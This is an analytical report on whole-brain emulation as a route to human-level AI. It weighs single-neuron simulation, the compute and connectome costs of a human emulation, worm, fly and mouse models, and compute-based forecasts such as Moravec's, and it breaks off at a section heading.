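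If a cell responds differently each time to the same input, a good simulation should reproduce the range of responses and how often each occurs. Schofield, Ghafourpour and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology*, trained a network to do this for two human neurons, using data from detailed models of each cell. At one current near the threshold, some of a cell's detailed models fired and others stayed silent. The new network reproduced both outcomes, while *NOBLE* (2025), an earlier substitute for the detailed models, predicted no firing. However, the differences among the detailed models reflect uncertainty about the cell's properties more than the cell's own randomness.

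### Three meanings of "simulated"

If "simulated" means predicting pulses over milliseconds, the claim is roughly true. Networks closely match detailed models, which match living cells in general character and sometimes to within the cells' own variability. The evidence is weakest for the conditions that matter most. Tests on human neurons used steady currents and inhibitory cells, and tests with thousands of active synapses measured predictions of a computer model, not of a living cell. Even so, steady improvement depends more on better recordings than on new ideas.

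If it means reproducing how synapses change over hours and days, the claim is not yet true. These changes are the likely basis of learning and memory. The best-known rule for them depends on timing. Let Δt be the time from an incoming pulse to the receiving cell's own pulse. The change in the synapse's strength is then

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative,

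where the As set the size of the change and the τs, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the pulses must be. A synapse that helps to make the cell fire grows stronger, and one that is active just too late grows weaker. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this rule misses the effects of pulse frequency and of bursts. More elaborate rules consider several pulses at once or follow the calcium that enters the cell.

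None of the tests described above checks such learning rules. Beniaguev and colleagues used six-second simulations with fixed synapse strengths, and a day is 14,400 times longer. This gap matters for human-level AI because an emulated engineer with fixed synapses might answer questions about bridges well, but would form no lasting memory of that morning's meeting and could not keep a job for long. The unknown learning rules are an even bigger obstacle to emulating whole brains.

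If "simulated" means reproducing the cell's chemistry, the claim is false. Programs that track individual atoms typically simulate no more than a few microseconds, even on very powerful computers, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. Coarser programs, which track concentrations and receptor states instead of atoms, work for single synapses, but the most detailed of them are too slow for networks.

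### How much of the cell has to be copied

A real neuron is far more complex than any model of it, which is a common objection to the neuron argument. A neuron switches genes on and off, builds proteins, and responds to hormones and to the non-neuronal cells around it. Details that look minor can also matter. Including NMDA receptors, for example, raised the number of layers a network needed to simulate a neuron from one to seven.

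Defenders of the argument reply that a simulation has to copy only what the neuron contributes to the brain's computation. Describing a transistor's electrical behavior exactly takes complicated equations with many parameters, but running a chip's software on another machine requires knowing only whether each transistor is on or off. Similarly, much of a neuron's chemistry serves only to keep the cell alive. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation in a similar way, requiring it to reproduce a brain's inner workings only down to a chosen level of detail. If that level is the whole cell, a fast substitute with the right inputs and outputs is enough, whatever happens inside it.

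The reply is right in principle, but the comparison with transistors makes the job look too easy. Engineers designed transistors to be either on or off, so they know what they can ignore. In a neuron, computation and housekeeping share the same parts. For example, the calcium that carries current into a dendrite also helps change the strength of synapses. Researchers have to find out by experiment which details a simulation can safely leave out, and for many of them nobody knows yet.

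The variability of living cells partly supports the reply. A brain that works with neurons as erratic as the parvalbumin cells can't depend on the exact output of each one. But random variation largely cancels out across many cells, while a model's mistakes may not. If 10,000 neurons each fire 40% too much or too little at random, their average is off by about 0.4%, but if a faulty model makes them all fire 40% too often, the average is off by 40%.

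## Calculating what a whole brain would need

If copying a brain is only a matter of scale, we need to know how much computing power and memory it would take and how much the wiring map would cost. We can estimate these roughly, but the answers depend heavily on how much of each cell the model has to reproduce.

### Multiplying one neuron by 86 billion

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, slightly fewer than the round hundred billion in Bostrom's estimate. Carlsmith's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected figures for the computation needed to simulate one neuron at several levels of detail. The figures for the simpler neuron models come from a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich.

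| Neuron model | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 to 13,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich's own model | 13,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer deep network | 20 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed compartment model | 10 trillion | 9 × 10²³ |

Izhikevich's model tracks a second variable alongside the voltage, which lets it produce bursts and other firing patterns that the integrate-and-fire model does not. Beniaguev and colleagues trained the deep network to imitate the kind of model in the last row. Carlsmith's figure for that row is a very loose guess.

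The totals differ by a factor of about two billion, but the fourth row's total depends more on the network design than on the neuron. The smallest substitute that Spieler and colleagues built for the same cell has about 8,000 parameters. At two operations per parameter per millisecond, simulating a whole brain with it would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the seven-layer network would need.

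Landauer's principle provides a check on the largest figure in the table. Under this physical limit, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The figure in the bottom row is over a hundred times that, so most of the arithmetic it counts probably goes toward detail that the brain doesn't use for thinking. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. One weakness is that the limit applies only to operations that erase information.

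Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These estimates cover any program that performs the brain's tasks equally well, even if it works quite differently inside. Copying a particular brain's workings may take more computation. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees put the necessary level of detail somewhere between a network of simple spiking neurons, which would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model of the cells' metabolism, which would take 10²⁵. They were not a random sample of neuroscientists, but they had thought about this problem more than most.

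### Synapses cost more than neurons

Multiplying by the number of neurons leaves out the synapses, of which a human brain has very roughly 170 trillion, or 2,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues included them in a "moderately complex" case. In this case, each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and each synapse weakens or strengthens for a few seconds after use. The program updates the whole model every tenth of a millisecond.

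The neurons in this case need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Updating a synapse takes only about eight operations, but there are so many synapses and steps that the total is far larger:

170 trillion synapses × 10,000 steps per second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Synapses therefore account for about 98% of the arithmetic. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an article by Schons, the same report's project lead, gives a total of about 10¹⁹ even for the simplest neuron models. This makes sense if the neurons hardly affect the total.

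Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second. At that speed, the detailed case needs about 200,000 chips. xAI's existing Colossus cluster has 100,000 H100s, which provide 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about half of what the brain model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues thought Colossus could run the model on its own, because they credited the cluster with over 100 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The chips reach such speeds only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, as AI models do. Brain wiring is sparse and irregular, since each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so the ordinary rate is a better guide.

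Even so, 200,000 chips is a small part of what the world already has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the chips sold so far are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. That figure dates from January 2026, and the group estimates that the stock had tripled over the previous year. By this measure, the brain model would take about 1.3% of the stock, but the true share is somewhat higher. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips have improved much more at that than at the ordinary arithmetic a brain simulation uses.

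Electricity is not a serious obstacle either. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, so the share needed for a whole brain would be about 130 megawatts. That is roughly the output of a small power station, though several million times what a real brain uses.

An event-driven program would need far fewer operations, because it calculates a synapse's state only when a pulse arrives. Neurons in the living brain probably fire about once a second or less on average, so a program that takes 10,000 steps a second makes nearly all of its synapse updates when no pulse has arrived. The event-driven calculation takes about 100 operations per pulse. At one pulse a second, all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also counted synaptic operations per pulse, and estimated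 a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The neurons then account for most of the computation, because their voltages change continuously and the program can't easily skip steps. The total is about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5,000 chips instead of 200,000. The real reduction would be smaller, since tracking so many separate events also takes computation, especially in dense networks where cells fire often.

### Memory and the links between chips

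Chips now do arithmetic so fast that memory and communication determine how many of them a whole-brain simulation would need. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. Memory capacity has also lagged. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

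In the detailed case, the program has to store about 16 bytes for each synapse, or 2.7 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses alone takes about 34,000 chips. El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes, could hold the whole model.

Reading that memory is harder than storing it. A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second has to read 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so this would take nine million chips, 45 times as many as the arithmetic requires. An event-driven program avoids most of this traffic because it skips idle synapses. It still reads from scattered locations in memory, which is slow, but it probably needs no more than tens of thousands of chips to keep up.

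The number of chips then depends mainly on how much the model has to store. Zanichelli and colleagues left out long-term changes in the synapses, and including them roughly doubles the storage, to about 5 petabytes. Using less precise numbers where precision doesn't matter reduces it to about 3.5 petabytes, which would take some 40,000 chips. If the program could also drop at least the weakest half of the synapses, 1 or 2 petabytes might be enough, which would take between 10,000 and 25,000 chips. Nobody has shown that a simulated brain would still work without those synapses, so 40,000 is the safer figure.

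Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so a fleet of 10,000 to 40,000 costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, human-level AI can cost up to five times as much as human labour, which is $1,000 an hour for a professional who costs $200 an hour. The emulation would therefore have to become 20 to 80 times cheaper to qualify.

It would also have to run at a useful speed, which depends on the links between chips. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, with only about 600 synapses each, on 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. It was slow mainly because chips had to wait for pulses from other chips.

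Adding more chips doesn't easily solve this. To run in real time, the machines have to calculate each step and exchange their pulses within a tenth of a millisecond. To run ten times faster, they have to do both within a hundredth of a millisecond, and with 20,000 H100s the neuron equations alone take slightly longer than that. An early emulation might therefore think at a few times human speed at best.

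### What the wiring map would cost

A connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and synapses, is a much larger expense than the computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first one, for the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary of their findings, projects about $1 by 2030. Multiplying each price by 86 billion gives the cost of a human map:

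| Price per neuron | Basis | Cost for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | Worm, 1986 | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Mouse and rat neurons, proofreading only | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Larval zebrafish, recent projects | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Price Schons gives for a $1 billion map | $860 million |

The zebrafish price is too low for human neurons, which are larger and branch more. Schons's figure of about $1,000 per rodent neuron is probably a better guide, though it excludes imaging. But Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, and so expects a first human map to cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the expected cost of a mouse map.

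Most connectomes so far have been made with electron microscopes. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. To follow the finest fibres, they need a resolution of about 10 nanometres, or a million billion points per cubic millimetre. The fastest machines cover about 200 million points a second in continuous use, so a mouse brain would take 20 of them four years. A human brain, at around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take 190,000 machine-years. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 machines at $0.5 million to $10 million each. Only a handful of laboratories own even a few.

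Expansion microscopy, the main alternative, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses. It can also show which proteins are present, including receptor types that electron microscopes can't tell apart. But the best demonstration took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Existing optics that are 56 times faster would cut this to about 16,000, on instruments that cost only a few hundred thousand dollars each, but they don't yet reach the necessary resolution.

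After imaging, software traces each neuron through the slices and people correct its mistakes. Proofreading the nearby branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 3.4 trillion hours, or a working year for 1.7 billion people. A program called PATHFINDER has reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, which would still leave 20 million working years. Mapping a human brain therefore requires software to do almost all of the proofreading. Another approach is to give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that the software can recognise a cell even after losing track of it. However, the viruses that deliver the genes for these markers through the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the cells have to make the proteins while the brain is still alive.

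The volume of data is less of a problem. At two bytes per point, images of a whole human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), or 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. But compression has shrunk similar images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. The same compression would reduce the total to about 19,000 petabytes, which the largest technology companies could store.

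### What could be ready by 2056

A buyer with enough money can already get the computing power for a moderately detailed emulation, and there are thirty years until 2056 for the price to fall by the necessary factor of 20 to 80. If links and memory kept improving at their past rates, links would be about 150 times faster by then and memory about 1,100 times faster, but neither would need to improve nearly that much. The hardware would be in doubt only for a much more detailed model. Simulating metabolism at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, for example, would take 150 billion H100s, ten thousand times the stock in January 2026.

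It is less certain whether the wiring map would be affordable in time. The price per neuron fell 165-fold between 1986 and about 2024, or roughly 13% a year. At that pace, the zebrafish price of $100 would reach $1 in about 2058, just after the stricter deadline. A starting price of $1,000 would get there in about 2075, just before the later one. Automated proofreading could well bring both dates forward, since labour is the largest cost and AI is improving quickly at this kind of work. Even at $1 per neuron, someone would have to spend $86 billion to map a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation.

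Recording the activity of every neuron in a human brain is not currently possible. Modellers want such recordings because the wiring alone doesn't fully determine how each cell responds. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, while Schons estimates that a human brain would require recording 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, which is 860,000 times as much data. According to the summary, the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade, and at that rate closing the gap would take some 85 years. Light also doesn't penetrate far enough into a large brain. Researchers would instead have to predict each cell's behaviour from its shape and molecules. Some evidence suggests this can work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, but nobody has done it for a whole brain. A scan of dead tissue also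 shows the synapses at only one moment, so it can't directly reveal the rules by which they change.

Schons's optimistic forecast is that the first human brain emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that a much smaller brain is successfully emulated first. The human emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because some chemical and physical steps take a fixed time. The stated margin of error is 20 to 50 extra years, so the forecast runs from the late 2040s, before the thirty-to-fifty-year window opens, to the end of the century.

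## Checking whether simulated neurons add up to a working brain

Even with the computer and the wiring map paid for, the simulated neurons would still have to behave like a brain once someone connected them. The neuron argument takes this for granted. In full, it goes:

1. Scientists can simulate a single neuron.
2. A brain consists of neurons and the connections between them.
3. The cost of a simulation grows in proportion to the number of neurons.
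4. Computing keeps getting cheaper.
5. Therefore, someone will eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence.

In online debates, one supporter reasoned that simulating a brain takes the time needed to simulate one neuron multiplied by the number of neurons, because the work of simulating nature doesn't explode as the number of parts grows. A critic answered that the work isn't proportional to the number of parts even for planets. Each planet pulls on all the others, so the work grows with the number of pairs. At the pace of Moore's law, a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, the critic expected the wait for a brain simulation to last from a century to millennia.

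The supporter is right that the work of simulating a brain grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, because a human neuron has about 2,000 synapses, not 86 billion. Going from one neuron to 86 billion therefore takes about 36 doublings of computing power, or 73 years at one doubling every two years. If the work grew with the number of pairs of neurons, it would take 73 doublings, or about 145 years. Existing computers can already run a moderately detailed model, so a shortage of computing power is no longer a reason to expect a wait of centuries.

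A lack of knowledge might be the obstacle to copying a brain. Although copying one doesn't take a theory of intelligence, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, that it does take a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. The five steps above leave out this requirement, and cheaper computing doesn't meet it. Small animals are a good test of whether knowledge is the obstacle, because simulating their brains takes so little computing power.

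### Forty years with a worm's wiring map

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring map in 1986, and Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Nobody has yet built a faithful working model of the worm, though one should have followed within a few years if wiring and computing power were enough.

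A history in the magazine Asterisk describes the main attempts. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University presented a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011. David Dalrymple planned to control and record the worm's neurons with light. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still unsolved in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

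The most advanced model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it has detailed compartment models of 136 neurons, a body with 96 muscles and a simulated fluid to move through. Sensory input from the body feeds back into the neurons, and the worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. However, the model's builders checked only five neurons against electrical recordings. They estimated the rest from neurons with similar functions, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

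Real worms also learn, sleep and search for food that has disappeared, but BAAIWorm does none of these. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) fairly describes it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime" rather than a digital twin of the nervous system.

### Fruit flies with and without the right wiring

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, more than 450 times as many as the worm's whole body. A consortium published a complete map of a female's brain in 2024. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

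The best-known whole-brain model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, is very simple. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire equation, and that the strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant. When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was silent during these tests, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

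In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu heads engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that the team chose by hand how a few of the brain's outputs would affect the body, and that software trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

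In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill, Bing Brunton and two other colleagues (2026) showed that a convincing walk proves little. They connected the worm's wiring to a fly's body, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although its brain came from an animal without legs. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

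A better test uses no training and compares the measured wiring with shuffled wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with 172,433 simple neurons from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept every setting at the value Shiu's team had published and put the network in a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, it reached 18%, so the measured wiring clearly matters.

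However, the brain model did less of the steering than one might conclude from those numbers. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the left and right and turned the fly, while the brain model only supplied a number for how attractive the smell was. In one arena, Minnick and colleagues replaced the region that produces this number with a constant, and the fly still found every source. In tests of the brain model outside the body, 7 of 15 known pathways behaved as they do in real flies.

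The newest work replaces more of these shortcuts. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes research presented at a November 2026 conference, in which researchers connected a map of the nerve cord to 96 simulated leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies.

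The same approach may not work as well for human brains. Mineault points out that a fly's wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and accounts for much of what its brain does, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A model that leaves out learning therefore misses less in a fly than it would in a person.

### A mouse cortex at rest

The largest detailed simulation of an animal's brain so far covers the cortex of a mouse. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, reports that it had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Each neuron was a detailed compartment model.

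The simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no body to control or task to perform. It covered only about a seventh of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain has about 120,000 neurons, so the team had to build most of the wiring from general data about cell types and the pathways between regions. The project shows that a supercomputer can simulate millions of detailed neurons, but not that these neurons do what a mouse's cortex does.

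Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one member of the team. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation lacked a human brain's connections, and there was no reason to expect it to think.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features and found that some features were missing from every model. The most obvious gap is synapse strength. A map shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong each one is, and it gives little information about how easily the receiving cell fires. Biologists can measure these properties in living cells with fine electrodes, but in practice only for about three neurons at a time, according to Asterisk.

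Maps can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In the fly model, software predicted from the images that two important neurons excite their neighbours, but in living flies these neurons inhibit them. The model neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump also failed to activate the muscle neuron it controls. The map doesn't include the electrical junctions that help carry this signal in the animal, and Minnick and colleagues had to add a connection by hand to make the pathway work.

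The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are a bigger problem. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls them the critical uncertainty. Since a detailed scan destroys the tissue, researchers can't follow the same synapses for days. They could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine them at set times. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements would cost $5 to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many are necessary. Small mistakes in these rules could matter, since antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep affect mood or memory without changing most of the wiring.

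Chemical signals also travel outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect distant cells for seconds to hours. One team activated worm neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, partly because of these chemicals. These findings are direct evidence against the second step of the neuron argument, since a brain evidently isn't just neurons and the connections between them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

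Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, nourish neurons and influence their signalling. Researchers don't yet know how much of this an emulation must reproduce. The fly model of Minnick and colleagues includes 6,281 glial cells but treats them as ordinary neurons. These cells hardly ever fire in the model, so it can't show what real glia contribute.

### How errors grow

An emulation has to stay accurate as well as start accurately. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε₀ grows exponentially:

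ε(t) = ε₀ e^(λt),

where λ sets the rate of growth. If the error doubles every second, then measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely buys only ten more seconds of accurate prediction. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so no model is likely to match a particular brain pulse for pulse for long.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because living brains are noisy and two identical brains would soon drift apart too. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way the original brain might have, even if the original actually behaved differently.

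Systematic errors are more serious because they can push the whole network into a state that no living brain would be in. This happened in the fly model when it used every synapse as recorded, without correction. One class of cells in its smell system was too excitatory, so a little input started a loop of activity that never stopped. About 68% of the cells that encode smells then responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly.

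The same fault spoiled the model's learning. Pairing a smell with a punishment signal taught the simulated fly to avoid the smell, but so did the punishment signal alone. The researchers had to cut the strength of that class of synapse to 15% before the simulated fly learned properly. They could find and correct the fault because biologists had already measured how living flies respond. No such measurements exist for most of the human brain.

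Simeon and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues review, trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 living worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for only about 20 seconds at most, and extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks received no information about what the worms were sensing, which explains part of the difficulty. The result therefore doesn't set a limit for emulations, though a human-level machine would have to work sensibly for months.

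### Whether brains are simpler than brain cells

Robin Hanson's *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* defends brain emulation despite all this. Hanson argues that ordinary AI needs a working substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation needs one only for what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change state and send signals out. He also thinks the difficulty of scanning and computing depends mainly on the cells.

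Although a brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, the best *substitute* for a brain could be simpler than the best substitute for a cell. This would require that evolution's way of producing intelligence depended on complicated details of the brain's cells, and that human engineers find a much simpler way. Hanson attributes the belief that intelligence is essentially simple to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he debated on the subject.

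Hanson bet that individual brain cells are simpler than human intelligence as a whole. People do a huge variety of things, and artificial systems at the time did very few of them. Even if each task had a simple solution, doing them all might take a complex system. But the cells that first process sight and sound seem to do fairly simple things for the brain, as most cells in other organs do for the body. One reader with laboratory experience disagreed, saying a network with a basic learning rule was easier to model than the full variety of real neurons and their chemistry.

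Hanson was probably right that simple models are enough for cells, or at least for many of them. The fly models reproduce several behaviours with identical integrate-and-fire units, which would be surprising if every cell's details were essential. But he was wrong to think that the other difficulties depend mainly on how complex the cells are. As the worm shows, even a simple equation for a neuron needs measured values, and a scan of dead tissue doesn't provide them all.

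Learning systems now do a wide range of mental work, which weakens Hanson's case for expecting emulation first. Their success doesn't quite show that intelligence is simple, because although the training procedure is simple, the trained networks are enormous and nobody fully understands them. But training produces this complexity without developers having to specify it, whereas someone copying a brain has to measure the brain's.

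### When a human emulation might arrive

| Forecaster | Made in | Brain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 2011 | Worm | Before 2020 (missed) |
| Schons | 2026 | Fly or larval zebrafish | About 2029 to 2034 |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse | 2030s, or up to 10 years later |
| Schons | 2026 | Human | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Online critic | About 2011 | Human | About 2360 |

The online critic used the worm to estimate how long it would take to simulate a human brain. The worm's map was then 25 years old, and the critic allowed another ten years to finish the simulation, for a total of 35. A human brain seemed to need about 100 times as much discovery, or 3,500 years, but early successes might attract enough researchers to speed up the work tenfold, which reduced the estimate to 350 years. The map is now forty years old, so the same calculation gives 500 years.

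Another commenter compared this with the Human Genome Project, where most of the work went into developing methods and the rest then went quickly. A third thought the main difficulty lay in the individual cells, in which case a working simulation of the worm would come only shortly before simulations of much larger brains. Research on flies supports these replies. Fly brains are hundreds of times larger than the worm's nervous system, yet models of them have arguably made more progress. One reason is that most worm neurons seem to use graded voltages instead of pulses. Another is that the worm twists so much as it crawls that researchers struggle to track its cells. Difficulty isn't proportional to the number of neurons, so scaling up from the worm is a poor way to estimate how hard larger brains will be to simulate.

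The optimistic forecasts also have weaknesses. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also forecasts simulations of fly and zebrafish brains within three to eight years and of a human brain in "a few decades", but it draws on the report that Schons led, so it isn't independent support. The field also has a history of overpromising. In 2013, the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the human brain and did not succeed.

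A human emulation also depends on success with smaller brains first. Suppose the stages are convincing emulations of a fly or fish, then a mouse, then a human, and each has an even chance of coming in time to reach the human stage by 2076 if the previous one succeeded. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 12%. These are rough guesses, but the chance by 2056 must be smaller, probably a few per cent.

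Help from advanced AI could bring emulation much sooner. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even with superintelligent AI, emulating a human would take at least about a year, because researchers would still need to prepare tissue, scan it and test the method on mice. But if human-level AI comes first, a later emulation does not make this report's forecast more likely, because the forecast has already come true.

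### What the neuron argument supports

The neuron argument is a good reason to think that human-level machines are possible. A human brain is a physical object that does human-level work, and nothing in the research on neurons, worms or flies suggests that it relies on a process no computer could reproduce. The known gaps are missing measurements and unknown rules, the kind research can fill. The forecast is about what machines can do, so it doesn't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious.

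The argument doesn't support a date for human-level AI. Its only step that involves time is the falling cost of computing, and enough computing power to simulate the worm's nervous system has been available for forty years. Predicting human-level AI by 2056 would also require a forecast of when neuroscientists will work out the rules of learning and measure the missing properties, and the argument gives no basis for one.

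The neuron argument should therefore change the starting probability very little. Davidson's combined estimate allowed a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible. If someone's starting figures of 10% by 2056 and 15% by 2076 included that allowance, and the neuron argument persuaded them to drop it, their estimates would rise to only about 11% and 17%.

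## Deriving a date from the growth of computing power

Although the neuron argument gives no date, forecasters have long tried to get one from computing power. They estimate how much computation a human-level machine needs and extend the growth in computing until it reaches that amount. If R is the amount needed, C the amount available now and g the factor by which C grows each year, the wait in years is

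t = log(R/C) / log(g).

Suppose a human-level machine needs a million times as much computation as today's machines provide. That would take about 40 years to reach if computing power doubles every two years, or six years if it grows tenfold every year. Errors in estimating this requirement matter less when growth is faster. If the estimate is 1,000 times too low, the predicted date is about 20 years too early with two-year doubling, but only three years too early with tenfold annual growth.

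### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec worked out how much arithmetic a computer needs to do the retina's job, then scaled the figure up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030.

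Computers reached ten trillion operations per second earlier than predicted. Bostrom reports that IBM was due to deliver a machine of that speed in 2000, for $85 million, and that the fastest supercomputer of 2005 was 26 times faster. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached the same speed in about 2017.

Readers disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict it for about 2010, when the supercomputer would be ready. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and took Moravec to mean between 2010 and 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The essayist Gwern said Moravec treated cheap computing as something researchers needed before they could really begin. The later dates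 fit the quoted passages better, so Moravec's forecast hasn't failed yet.

### Bostrom's range

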